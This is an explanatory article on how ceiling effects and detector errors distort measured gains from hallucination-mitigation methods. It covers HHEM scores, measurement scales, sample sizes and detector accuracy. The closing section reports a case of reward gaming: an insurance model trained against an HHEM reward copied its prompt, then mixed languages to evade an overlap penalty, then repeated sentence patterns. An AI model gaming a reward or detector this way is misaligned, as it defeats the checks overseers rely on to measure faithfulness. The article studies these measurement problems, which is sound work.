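# Ceiling effects in hallucination benchmarks: measuring mitigation when the baseline is already strong

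## What do hallucination scores measure, and what is a ceiling effect?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write things that are false or that the document they are summarizing does not support. Mitigation methods aim to reduce hallucination by changing how a model is trained, how its instructions are worded, or how it chooses its output words. Researchers usually test a method by running a model with and without it on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks), using an automatic detector to decide which outputs contain hallucinations, and comparing the two scores. How much that comparison can show depends on what the score measures and how well the model already did without the method.

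### Faithfulness and factuality

A model's output can fail on faithfulness, which is agreement with the source text the model received, or on factuality, which is agreement with facts about the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with questions about the Olympics. In one example, a user supplies a document saying that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they were held. The model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document. In another example, a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo 2021. After the Paris games, that answer is a factual error, but it isn't unfaithful because the model received no source text.

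Bang and colleagues would not call the Tokyo answer a hallucination. They reserve the word for output that conflicts with the input or the training data, and the Tokyo answer matches the training data. Others commonly use the word for anything false or unsupported. This wider usage does little harm as long as readers keep track of which standard a score is based on, because a method can improve results on one standard without changing the other. For instance, a model that learns to decline questions when it is uncertain will hallucinate less, but its factual knowledge will stay the same.

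### From a pair of texts to a hallucination rate

HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, is a detector from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents. It measures only faithfulness, by comparing an output with a source text. It returns a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the source gives no evidence for the output and 1 means that the source fully supports it. In one example on HHEM's model card, the source gives Berlin as the capital of France and the output gives Paris. HHEM scores this pair 0.011, even though the output is true, because the source does not support it.

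The order of the texts matters. With "I am in California" as the source and "I am in United States" as the output, the score is 0.65. Swap them and it falls to 0.13, since being in the United States does not put anyone in California. (The 0.65 is worth noticing too. The source supports that claim completely, and the score is still a long way from 1.)

A threshold then determines which summaries count as hallucinations. On its public leaderboard, which ranks language models by how often their summaries hallucinate, Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries below that threshold, and the factual consistency rate is the remainder, so a 4% hallucination rate means a 96% consistency rate. Each summary counts at most once, so a long summary with one wrong date adds as much to the rate as one that is entirely invented, provided the detector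 catches both. If a model declines to summarize an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the rate and reports a separate answer rate, so that readers can spot a model whose hallucination rate is low only because it skipped the hard articles.

The 0.5 threshold is a convention that Vectara's documentation page, *Hallucination evaluation*, suggests as a starting point. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a study that checked AI-written claims against their cited sources, recomputed its results at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. Its main detector was a different model, with HHEM as a second check. The absolute figures changed with the threshold, but the main comparison came out the same way at every setting. A score of "96% consistent" therefore means 96% as measured by one detector at one threshold.

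### A mean score is not a consistency rate

Published papers summarize HHEM scores either as the share above the threshold or as the mean, and the two numbers respond to different changes. Suppose a hundred summaries all score 0.90 and a mitigation method raises each one to 0.99. The mean rises by 0.09, but the share stays the same because it was already 100%. Now suppose instead that ten of the hundred score 0.45 and a method raises only those ten to 0.55. The share rises by ten percentage points, while the mean rises by 0.01.

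Vectara describes the score from its commercial HHEM as calibrated, so that 0.95 means a 95% chance that the summary is free of hallucinations. If that is right, about ten of the hundred summaries scored at 0.90 should contain a hallucination, even though the consistency rate is 100%.

In real results, the mean score and the consistency rate can differ slightly. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (Zhang, Wang and Meng, 2025) reports both for ten small language models, using "accuracy" for the consistency rate, the share of summaries scoring above 0.5, and "hallucination score" for one minus the mean. The best of the ten, Google's gemma-7b-it, has an accuracy of 0.75 and a hallucination score of 0.21, so its mean is 0.79. The two measures can also rank models differently. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a higher consistency rate than Llama-2-7b-chat (0.68 to 0.66) but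 a lower mean (0.73 to 0.74). Those gaps are too small to support a ranking in either direction, but the effects of mitigation methods on strong models are often about that size. A claim that "the HHEM score rose by two points" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the mean or the consistency rate rose.

Some papers avoid the confusion by reporting both measures. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of AI-written summaries of clinical trials, used another detector that scores one sentence at a time. For each summary, the study computed both the mean sentence score and the fraction of sentences scoring above 0.5.

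Even a perfectly faithful model may average less than 1.0. In *Score Generation Discrepancy in vectara/hallucination_evaluation_model*, dhruv01, a user of the open HHEM, gave it the same text as both source and output. The score was about 0.93, although no output could be more faithful than an exact copy. Vectara replied that much of the training data comes from summarization, where the output is normally shorter than the source, so the score may partly reflect how good the text is as a summary. This is one user's report about an unusual kind of input, and it does not establish a cap on the score.

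### Which HHEM?

HHEM has several versions, and only two of them are open. Vectara released the first, HHEM-1.0, in November 2023, according to Vectara's *HHEM v2*. It could handle only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) across the two texts combined. HHEM-2.0 followed in April 2024 without that limit, but was available only on Vectara's platform. HHEM-2.1 came later that year in a commercial version and an open one, HHEM-2.1-Open, which anyone can download and run on an ordinary desktop computer. Vectara's *Evaluate factual consistency*, a reference page for programmers, lists the commercial HHEM-2.3 as the default and HHEM-2.2 as retired.

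The same summary can pass or fail depending on the version of HHEM. In an example from Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, a summary of a passage about the film *Boyhood* names a director and two writers, though the passage mentions neither directing nor writing. HHEM-1.0 scored the summary at 0.98, a confident pass, and HHEM-2.1 scored it at 0.26. Vectara picked the example to advertise the newer model, so it is weak evidence of how often the versions disagree, but it does show that their scores are not interchangeable. The leaderboard has also changed detectors. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe it as running on HHEM-2.1-Open, whereas Vectara's later *Hallucination Detection* names HHEM-2.3. A research group that scores its own model with the open version and takes a rival's score from the leaderboard may therefore be comparing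 results from two different detectors.

Other benchmarks count hallucinations differently. FActScore and RAGAS, two methods that Tamber and colleagues describe, split an output into separate claims and check each one, so a summary with nine sound claims and one bad one can score 90% even though it would fail if judged as a whole. Short-answer tests ask factual questions and mark the replies right or wrong. One of these, PreciseWikiQA, is part of *HalluLens* and draws its questions from Wikipedia. Other benchmarks use a general-purpose language model, known as a judge model, to do the grading. The FACTS Grounding leaderboard combines the judgments of three such models, and Tamber and colleagues' own FaithJudge gives its judge other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. All of these methods produce a score that cannot go above 100%.

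### The training methods under test

Many of the mitigation methods that researchers test this way are forms of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers word for word. At each position, only the example's next word counts as correct, and training makes the model more likely to produce it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. To reduce hallucination, a researcher can pair a faithful summary with one that contains an invented detail.

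Knowledge distillation trains a "student" model to match the word probabilities of a "teacher", usually a larger model. If the teacher gives one next word a probability of 60% and another 30%, the student learns both probabilities, whereas SFT would teach it a single word. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) compares distillation with SFT on news summaries and reports that the distilled models hallucinated less overall. On one of its two datasets, however, a distilled Llama-2 model did better than the SFT version on factual consistency but slightly worse on factual rate, a measure designed specifically to detect hallucinations.

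### Baseline, headroom and the ceiling

The baseline is the score of the comparison model, which doesn't use the mitigation method. This model may have had other training, like the SFT version in the distillation study just described. Headroom is the difference between the baseline and the best possible score. For a consistency rate with a maximum of 100%, headroom is 30 points at a baseline of 70% and 3 points at 97%.

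Suppose two pupils take an easy arithmetic exam with a maximum of 100 marks. One scores 55 and the other 97. After the same month of tutoring, they sit a similar exam and score 80 and 99. The second pupil could not have gained more than three marks whatever she learned, so her smaller gain doesn't show that the tutoring did much less for her. She may have learned algebra, for example, which the exam doesn't test. This is a ceiling effect, in which real differences are hidden because scores are close to the maximum. It can also hide differences between pupils, since one who finds the exam comfortable and one who could have passed it years ago will both score near 99.

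We can't tell from the second pupil's two extra marks how much she learned. She may have learned a great deal, or the tutor may have spent the month on material she had already mastered.

When researchers report hallucination rates, a ceiling effect is called a floor effect because lower scores are better. A strong model with a 3% hallucination rate is close to the floor of 0%, and its 97% consistency rate is equally close to the ceiling of 100%. Either way, the model can improve by at most three percentage points.

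Suppose a mitigation method raises a weak model's consistency rate from 70% to 80% and a strong model's from 96% to 97%. The method may do little for strong models, perhaps because they already do most of what it teaches. If so, a developer with a strong model should work on something else. Or the method may work about as well on both models, and the strong model's gain is small only because its score could rise by at most four points. In that case, dropping the method would be a mistake.

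## How does a high baseline shrink the visible gain?

A hypothetical mitigation method halves every model's odds of hallucination, the ratio of hallucinated outputs to sound ones. A weak model that hallucinates in 30 of every 100 summaries has odds of 30:70. The method cuts these to 15:70, or 15 hallucinated summaries in every 85, so the rate falls to 17.6%. For a model that starts at 10%, the odds fall from 10:90 to 5:90 and the rate to 5.3%. For a strong model that starts at 2%, the odds fall from 2:98 to 1:98 and the rate to 1.0%.

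The method roughly doubles the odds of a consistent answer for both models, but it raises the weak model's consistency rate from 70% to 82.4% and the strong model's only from 98% to 99%. Most readers who saw a chart of these rates would conclude that the method is good for weak models and nearly useless for strong ones.

### Three scales for one effect

Write p for the baseline hallucination rate and q for the rate with the method, both as fractions. There are three common ways to express the improvement:

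- Point gain = p − q, multiplied by 100 to give percentage points
- Relative reduction = (p − q) / p
- Change in log-odds = ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm

| Baseline rate | Rate with the method | Point gain | Relative reduction | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.6% | 12.4 | 41% | −0.69 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 | 47% | −0.69 |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 49% | −0.69 |

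The last column is constant because halving any number lowers its natural logarithm by 0.69. The method therefore helps strong models less when the gain is measured in percentage points, equally when it is measured in log-odds, and slightly more when it is measured as relative reduction.

Point gains shrink because a mitigation that lowers the hallucination rate from p to q cannot reduce it by more than p. Log-odds have no such limit. They keep falling as the rate approaches zero, so equal steps in log-odds become smaller and smaller steps in points. Raising a consistency rate from 50% to 60% is the same step in log-odds as raising it from 98% to about 98.7%.

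Relative reduction and log-odds nearly agree for strong models, because odds of 2:98 are almost the same as a rate of 2 in 100. They differ more for weak models, so halving the odds gives a 49% relative reduction for the strong model at the bottom of the table but only 41% for the weak model at the top.

### Relative reduction is the share of headroom closed

When the ceiling is 100%, the relative reduction in hallucinations equals the share of headroom that a method closes. A model with hallucination rate p has a consistency rate of 1 − p, which leaves headroom of p. A method that lowers the hallucination rate from p to q raises the consistency rate by p − q, so it closes (p − q) / p of the headroom. For example, a method that removes half of a model's hallucinations closes half of its headroom.

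Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *XDecideBench*, applied this measure to a similar problem, though their models chose among fixed answers and wrote no summaries. They compared three models fine-tuned for such choices with the general models they were built on. On fresh test data, fine-tuning added 4.8 points more accuracy in languages that are rare on the web than in common ones. This larger gain need not mean a special benefit for rare languages, because the general models also made more mistakes in those languages, and fine-tuning removed about the same share of mistakes in both groups. The share was 3.4 percentage points lower in the rare languages, and the whole 90% interval (−7.3 to +0.6) lay inside the 8-point margin that the researchers had set in advance as close enough to equal. The result is somewhat fragile, because when they read the general models' answers in a different way, the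 rare languages still gained more points but the test for equal shares failed.

The share of headroom closed also depends on where the ceiling is. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a small model on its own programs that had passed an automatic check. Strozzi divided gains by headroom because a type of task that starts lower will gain more points for the same effort. In one run, the share of easier tasks that the model could solve at least once in eight tries rose from 46.0% to 51.5% after the first round, closing 10% of the headroom below 100%. But before this training, the model could solve only 68% of the tasks even with 64 tries, and Strozzi concluded that the training brought out abilities the model already had without extending them. If 68% is the practical ceiling, the same 5.5 points closed 25% of the headroom.

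Hallucination scores can also have a ceiling below 100%, for instance when a detector wrongly flags faithful summaries. For any ceiling, the share of headroom closed is the rise in the score divided by the gap between the baseline score and the ceiling. This share equals the relative reduction only when the ceiling is 100%.

### How many outputs it takes to see the gain

A small gain is also harder to tell apart from luck. Suppose researchers run the model without the method on one random set of articles and with the method on another. Even if the method did nothing, the two hallucination rates would differ a little by chance. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the usual formula for how many outputs each arm of such a comparison needs (an arm is one of the two groups):

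n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The terms in square brackets measure the noise. Each output either contains a hallucination or doesn't, and a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Adding the variances of both arms and dividing by n gives the variance of the difference between their rates. The square root of that variance is the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance.

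The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. If the method does nothing, the observed difference will be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction, only 5% of the time, so researchers treat anything larger as a real effect. The 0.84 comes from the power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. For the observed difference to have an 80% chance of exceeding 1.96 standard errors, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.80 in all. Setting p − q equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

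For the strong model, the bracketed terms sum to 0.0196 + 0.0100 = 0.0296, and the squared gain is 0.0099², or about 0.000098. Dividing the sum by the squared gain gives about 302. Multiplying that by 7.85, the square of the unrounded value of 2.80, gives about 2,370 outputs per arm.

| Baseline rate | Outputs needed per arm | Hallucinations expected without the method | Hallucinations expected with it |
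|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 183 | 55 | 32 |
| 10% | 489 | 49 | 26 |
| 2% | 2,370 | 47 | 24 |

Testing the strong model takes about thirteen times as many outputs as testing the weak one. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculation, uses a slightly different formula that pools the two arms to estimate the noise. That formula gives almost the same answers (about 186, 492 and 2,374).

The last two columns show that researchers must observe nearly the same number of hallucinations in every row, but a strong model has to generate far more outputs to produce them. Noise also falls near the ceiling, but not enough to offset the smaller gain. When hallucinations are rare, cutting the baseline hallucination rate to a quarter cuts the gain to about a quarter but the noise only to about half. At a 1% baseline rate, each arm would need roughly 4,700 outputs.

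A thousand questions can be too few to detect an improvement when the baseline is already strong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, and works through an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. But a model with a 98% consistency rate can gain at most two points. With 1,000 independent outputs per arm, the method that halves the odds would have about a 98% chance of showing a significant gain at the 10% baseline, but only a 44% chance at the 2% baseline.

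The problem is worse in smaller studies. With 200 summaries per arm, the weak model would produce about 60 hallucinations without the method and 35 with it, a difference that would usually be significant. The strong model would produce about four and two. That difference can't be distinguished from chance, and the counts are too low for the formula, which Gan recommends only when each arm is expected to contain at least five cases of each outcome. A researcher who then writes that the method "significantly reduced hallucination in the weak model but had no significant effect on the strong one" has learned almost nothing about the method's effect on the strong model.

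Gaps of a point or less can be hard to confirm even on a very large test. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. The top two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored just under 90% and were 0.8 points apart, a gap that was not significant after correction for the 36 pairs of models compared. By the formula above, a single comparison with 80% power to detect a gap that size would need about 23,000 questions per model. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, which meant treating the samples as independent. Comparing two models question by question on a shared set usually takes fewer questions.

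Sampling more outputs reduces noise, but it doesn't settle which scale to use when comparing gains. Even with a million outputs per arm, the weak model would gain 12.4 points and the strong one 1.0, and researchers would still disagree about what that difference means.

### Loftus and the interactions that vanish

Statisticians call a difference in a method's effect between groups an interaction. Whether one exists can depend on the measurement scale, and psychologists have argued for decades about what follows from that. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Geoffrey Loftus (1978) illustrated the problem with an imaginary memory experiment. People study material under one of two conditions and try to recall it after 5 or 20 seconds. Recall drops over time in both conditions, but more in the second. A researcher would naturally report that people forget faster in the second condition.

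Loftus objected that nobody can see forgetting directly. The experiment measures the probability of a correct answer, but the researcher wants to know about a hidden variable, the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four curves that could link quality to recall. On all four, better information always meant better recall, but the curves had different shapes. Applied to the same recall data, two of the curves implied that quality declined faster in the second condition, one implied that it declined equally in both, and one implied that it declined faster in the first.

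*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the same effect with a car journey, an example borrowed from Loftus. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, whereas speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The increase is 10 km/h both times, so its effect doesn't depend on the starting speed when measured in speed, but there is a large interaction when the effect is measured in time.

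Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction removable if some rescaling that keeps all the scores in the same order can make it disappear. The halved-odds example is removable because changing from points to log-odds is a rescaling of this kind. No such rescaling can remove the interaction if the method raises the weak model's consistency rate and lowers the strong model's, or if the weak model starts behind and overtakes the strong one. For example, if a method takes a weak model from 70% to 99% and a strong one from 96% to 97%, the weak model's gain covers the strong model's entire gain and more, so it is larger on every such scale.

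Loftus's argument supports a conclusion when a strong and a weak model gain equal points, but not when the strong model gains fewer. Suppose the curve from hidden quality to visible score flattens toward the top, as the log-odds curve does above 50%. If the strong model gains fewer points, the flattening alone could explain the difference, so we can't tell which model improved more. If both gain the same number of points, the strong model must have improved more in hidden quality, because each point takes a larger improvement on the flatter part of the curve.

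Few researchers seem to have understood this. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, a graph with a removable interaction and a conclusion about the hidden process behind it. Only four identified the problem. In a year of articles from a journal on aging, they also found 66 significant interactions of the simplest kind and classed four as clearly not removable.

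Wagenmakers and colleagues reject the idea that log-odds are the true scale and percentage points a distorted picture of it, because a transformation can make the numbers tidy without matching the process that produced them. Suppose that, unlike the method above, a checker catches and fixes half of all hallucinated summaries, whichever model wrote them. The weak model's rate falls from 30% to 15% and the strong model's from 2% to 1%. In log-odds, the weak model improves by 0.89 and the strong one by 0.70. A researcher who always converted to log-odds would therefore conclude that the checker helps the strong model less, even though the relative reduction is 50% for both.

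One remedy is to work out how the hidden process produces the score and then analyze the process. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models*, part of a debate about statistical methods in psychology, expresses doubt that this helps researchers in practice, because an interaction found on the theoretical scale still depends on that scale having some special status. The difficulty is greater for hallucination because there is no agreed theory of what a mitigation method changes inside a model or how that change affects the hallucination rate.

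### Which scale answers which question

Loftus assumed that a response probability is interesting only for what it reveals about something else. That is reasonable for a memory researcher, who has no use for the recall scores themselves, but much less so for a company whose customers read AI-written summaries. The hallucination rate matters to the company in its own right because it measures how often customers will encounter errors. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept interactions of this kind, as long as nobody uses them to make claims about the hidden process.

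Over 100,000 summaries, the method that halves the odds would prevent about 12,400 hallucinations in the weak model and 1,000 in the strong one. If it costs one cent per summary, each prevented hallucination costs about eight cents with the weak model and a dollar with the strong model. The strong model produces only 2,000 hallucinations, so no method could prevent more than that. The small point gain is thus a real practical limit. Whether the method is still worth using depends on the harm a hallucination does, so a dollar is easier to justify for preventing a wrong drug dose than for preventing an error in a film summary.

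So percentage points are the right scale for deciding where to spend money or estimating how many errors users will be spared. Relative reduction suits a team that has already chosen a strong model and wants to know what share of its remaining hallucinations will go away. If reviewers correct every hallucination by hand, a 49% reduction removes about half of their corrections, whether they started with 2,000 or 30,000. Log-odds suit comparisons of a method's strength across models, if there is some reason to think the method changes the odds by a constant factor. If it acts more like the checker, relative reduction is the better scale for that comparison too.

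In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan show how the choice of scale can reverse a decision. In their simulated data, a mentoring program cuts the share of employees who quit from 46.0% to 32.1% among those working on site during a pandemic, and from 4.5% to 1.1% among those working remotely. The on-site group has the larger reduction in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), while the remote group has the larger relative reduction (76% against 30%) and the larger change in log-odds. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible during the pandemic should mentor the on-site staff. But if the high on-site quitting rate is temporary, the company may do better to mentor remote staff afterward, because the program reduces their underlying inclination to quit by more. Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting results on every scale a reader could reasonably want.

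Doing so can settle some cases quickly. Take again the method that raises a weak model's consistency rate from 70% to 80% and a strong model's from 96% to 97%. The weak model's hallucination rate falls by a third and the strong model's by a quarter. In log-odds, the improvements are 0.54 and 0.30. The strong model gains less on all three scales, so the lack of headroom cannot be the whole explanation if the rates are exact, but they may not be. The strong model would have reached 97.3% if the method had also removed a third of its hallucinations, and 97.6% if its log-odds had risen as much as the weak model's. The evidence for a weaker effect on the strong model is therefore a shortfall of 0.3 to 0.6 points, which could easily arise by chance in a test of a few hundred summaries.

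## How do detector errors change the ceiling?

The examples so far have treated the measured hallucination rate as the true one, but detectors make mistakes. They flag some outputs that contain no hallucinations, and these false alarms lower the ceiling, so even a model that never hallucinates scores below 100%. They also miss some hallucinations, which can make a flawed model look nearly perfect.

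### The observed rate

Write p for the true hallucination rate. The detection rate d is the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of sound outputs that it flags. A fraction p of all outputs contain a hallucination, and the detector flags d of them. The other 1 − p are sound, and it flags f of them. Adding the two gives:

observed rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

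Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, and a mitigation method cuts a strong model's true hallucination rate from 4% to 2%. Without the method, 40 of every 1,000 summaries contain a hallucination. The detector flags 32 of them and about 29 of the 960 sound summaries, so the observed hallucination rate is 6.1%. With the method, it flags 16 of the 20 hallucinated summaries and about 29 of the 980 sound ones, so the observed rate is 4.5%. The method removed half of the hallucinations, but the observed rate fell by only a quarter. Even if a method removed every hallucination, the detector would still flag 30 of every 1,000 summaries, so the model's observed consistency rate would be 97%.

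False alarms hide much less of a weak model's improvement. If the method also halves a weak model's true rate, from 30% to 15%, the observed rate falls from 26.1% to 14.6%. The true relative reduction is 50% for both models, but the observed reduction is only 25% for the strong model, compared with 44% for the weak one. Using log-odds doesn't solve the problem, because the strong model's true improvement of 0.71 is observed as 0.31, while the weak model's improvement of 0.89 is observed as 0.73.

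Rearranging the formula suggests a remedy:

observed rate = f + (d − f) × p

Subtracting the 3% false-alarm rate from the strong model's observed rates leaves 3.08% and 1.54%, a reduction of exactly half. The mitigation therefore closed half of the headroom, measured from a ceiling of 97% instead of 100%. This calculation requires only the false-alarm rate, as long as neither of the detector's error rates changes between the two runs. Near the ceiling, though, the estimate of that rate has to be very precise. An estimate of 2% would give a reduction of 38%, and an estimate of 4% would give 74%.

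Detector errors also increase the sample size a test needs. By the formula given earlier, showing the fall from 4% to 2% would take about 1,140 outputs per arm with a perfect detector and about 3,300 with this one.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for judge models that mark answers right or wrong, and notes that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With the error rates above, misses and false alarms cancel out at a true hallucination rate of about 13%. The measured rate is too low for models above that point and too high for models below it, so the measured gap between weak and strong models is smaller than the true gap.

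### When the detector misses subtle errors

Suppose a detector never raises a false alarm but catches only blatant errors. A model hallucinates in 10% of its summaries, blatantly in 2% and subtly in 8%. Its measured consistency rate is 98%, so it appears to have two points of headroom when it has ten. A method that fixes half of the subtle errors won't change the score. One that fixes only the blatant errors will raise the score to 100% and leave 8% of the summaries wrong.

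A low detection rate doesn't distort the measured relative reduction if it is the same before and after mitigation. A detector that caught a random fifth of all hallucinations would show a fall from 10% to 5% as a fall from 2% to 1%. The measurement is distorted when the errors a method removes are easier or harder to detect than the ones it leaves behind.

Some errors are very subtle. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, Grok-3 summarized a news article about an explosion at a plant that made a "reportedly carcinogenic" chemical and dropped the word "reportedly". It also changed "no reports" of casualties or leaks from an earlier explosion to "no casualties or leaks". The summary is more certain than the evidence, even though almost every word in it has a match in the source.

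### How HHEM compares with human labels

The hardest published test of detectors on such cases is probably *FaithBench*. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, started from the summaries on Vectara's leaderboard and kept the articles on which five detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, disagreed most. The first version has 660 summaries: ten models from eight families, each summarizing the same 66 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect passages and gave each a label:

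- **Unwanted:** it contradicts the source, or adds something that is neither in the source nor true.
- **Benign:** the source doesn't support it, but common sense or general knowledge does, and a reader might welcome it.
- **Questionable:** people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

A summary with none of these labels is consistent, and any other summary takes its worst label. The results depend heavily on which labels count as hallucinations. GPT-4o hallucinated in 39% of these hard summaries if only unwanted cases count, and in 66% if all three labels do. Counting all three also drops Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fourth place to seventh.

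Bao and colleagues scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector flags and the share of sound summaries it passes. Plain accuracy would be misleading near the ceiling, because a detector that never flagged anything would be correct on 98% of the outputs of a model with a 2% hallucination rate, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. On *FaithBench*, HHEM-2.1-Open scored 51.4%, and the best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 57.7%.

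Tamber and colleagues later tested detectors on a 750-summary version of *FaithBench*, leaving out the benign and questionable cases, and on three other sets of human-labeled summaries. AggreFact has summaries by older models, RAGTruth has summaries by models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2, and TofuEval has summaries of meetings. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy when it judged a whole summary at once.

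| Detector | FaithBench | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.6% | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 55.7% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.5% | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% |
| o3-mini-high as judge | 68.8% | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% |

Doubling a detector's balanced accuracy and subtracting 100% gives d − f, the fraction of a true change in the hallucination rate that appears in the observed rate. For HHEM-2.1-Open on *FaithBench*, this is about 5%, so a true fall of ten percentage points would appear as half a point. On RAGTruth, it would appear as 2.9 points.

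The *FaithBench* result understates HHEM's accuracy on ordinary summaries, because the benchmark deliberately excludes easy cases and chose its articles based on disagreements among detectors, including HHEM. Still, a strong model makes few blatant errors, so the hard cases may be representative of the errors it still makes.

HHEM also did badly on summaries that nobody had selected for detector disagreement. Zhang and colleagues ran it on HaluEval, a benchmark whose hallucinations ChatGPT wrote. On short question-and-answer pairs, HHEM caught 67.2% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13.4% of the sound answers. On summaries, it caught only 32.2% and wrongly flagged 20.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to HHEM giving each summary a single score. If most of the sentences are right, one wrong sentence may not pull the score below the threshold. Checking smaller segments, and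 failing the summary if any segment failed, raised the detection rate to more than 50% but also raised the false-alarm rate to about 31%.

HHEM also misses some kinds of error more often than others. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) took 51 five-sentence summaries of Expedia customer-service conversations and had GPT-4o write two altered versions of the sentences. One version contradicted the source, for instance by changing a booking charge from 1,078.84 to 899.50 Canadian dollars. The other kept the original fact and added an unsupported one, such as that the charge was roughly the price of a new iPhone 14. They then swapped altered sentences into the summaries one at a time.

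Jing and colleagues reported HHEM-1.0's scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The unaltered summaries averaged 4.25. The average fell to 1.55 when all five sentences contradicted the source, but only to 3.27 when all five contained an unsupported addition. If the rescaling was linear, 3.27 is about 0.57 on HHEM's usual scale, so a typical summary with an unsupported addition in every sentence would still pass the 0.5 threshold. Later versions of HHEM may do better. Fine-tuning HHEM on artificial examples lowered the average for additions to 1.08, which suggests that the weakness comes from the training data and that a developer can fix it.

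More recent work has not found a detector without such problems. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of hallucination metric on dialogue and question answering, and only GPT-4 as a judge agreed consistently with people. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a human-labeled benchmark with much longer source texts. Current detectors fell well short of the benchmark's ceiling, and a basic judge model was competitive with specialized detectors.

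### FaithJudge

When Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge grades a *FaithBench* summary, it gives its judge model the other nine labeled summaries of the same article. Without these examples, a judge might miss that a summary left out the word "reportedly".

With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy on *FaithBench* rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and 27 of the 203 consistent ones (13%). It also ranked the ten models more as the annotators did, putting six of the 45 possible pairs in the wrong order, compared with 16 for Vectara's HHEM leaderboard. Its main weakness is benign hallucinations, since it flagged only 34 of 84. The method also needs human labels for every article in the test, so researchers can't run it on new documents without first collecting labels for them.

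FaithJudge's false-alarm rate depends on the material, so a rate of 13% on one benchmark doesn't put its ceiling at 87% on another. For any detector better than chance, a model's observed rate equals f plus a positive amount, which makes the observed rate an upper limit on the false-alarm rate for that model's outputs. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, which adds question answering and other tasks, Tamber and colleagues report an observed rate of 6.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the false-alarm rate for that model's outputs must be about 6% or less.

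### Raising the score without removing false claims

The corrections above assume that d and f stay the same when a mitigation method changes the model. Training can break that assumption, as the following invented cases show.

| Case | True rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 80% | 3% | 6.1% |
| Half of the hallucinations disappear | 2% | 80% | 3% | 4.5% |
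| The hallucinations become harder to detect | 4% | 40% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Sound summaries stay closer to the source's wording | 4% | 80% | 1.4% | 4.5% |

Only the second row is an improvement in faithfulness, but all three kinds of training produce the same score.

The last row is realistic because many detectors' scores depend on wording. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found them biased against heavily paraphrased outputs and outputs that draw on distant parts of the source. A model that learns to copy phrases will therefore set off fewer false alarms. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that copying the whole article would technically avoid hallucination, and the exact copy that one user gave HHEM scored about 0.93, far above the threshold.

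*An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) describes a model built on Qwen3-32B, with HHEM supplying both the training reward and the final measurement. Under the first version of the reward, the model began copying its prompt word for word. The developers penalized overlapping text, and the model started mixing Chinese and English, which got around the overlap check. When they penalized mixed languages, the model began repeating sentence patterns, so they penalized that as well.

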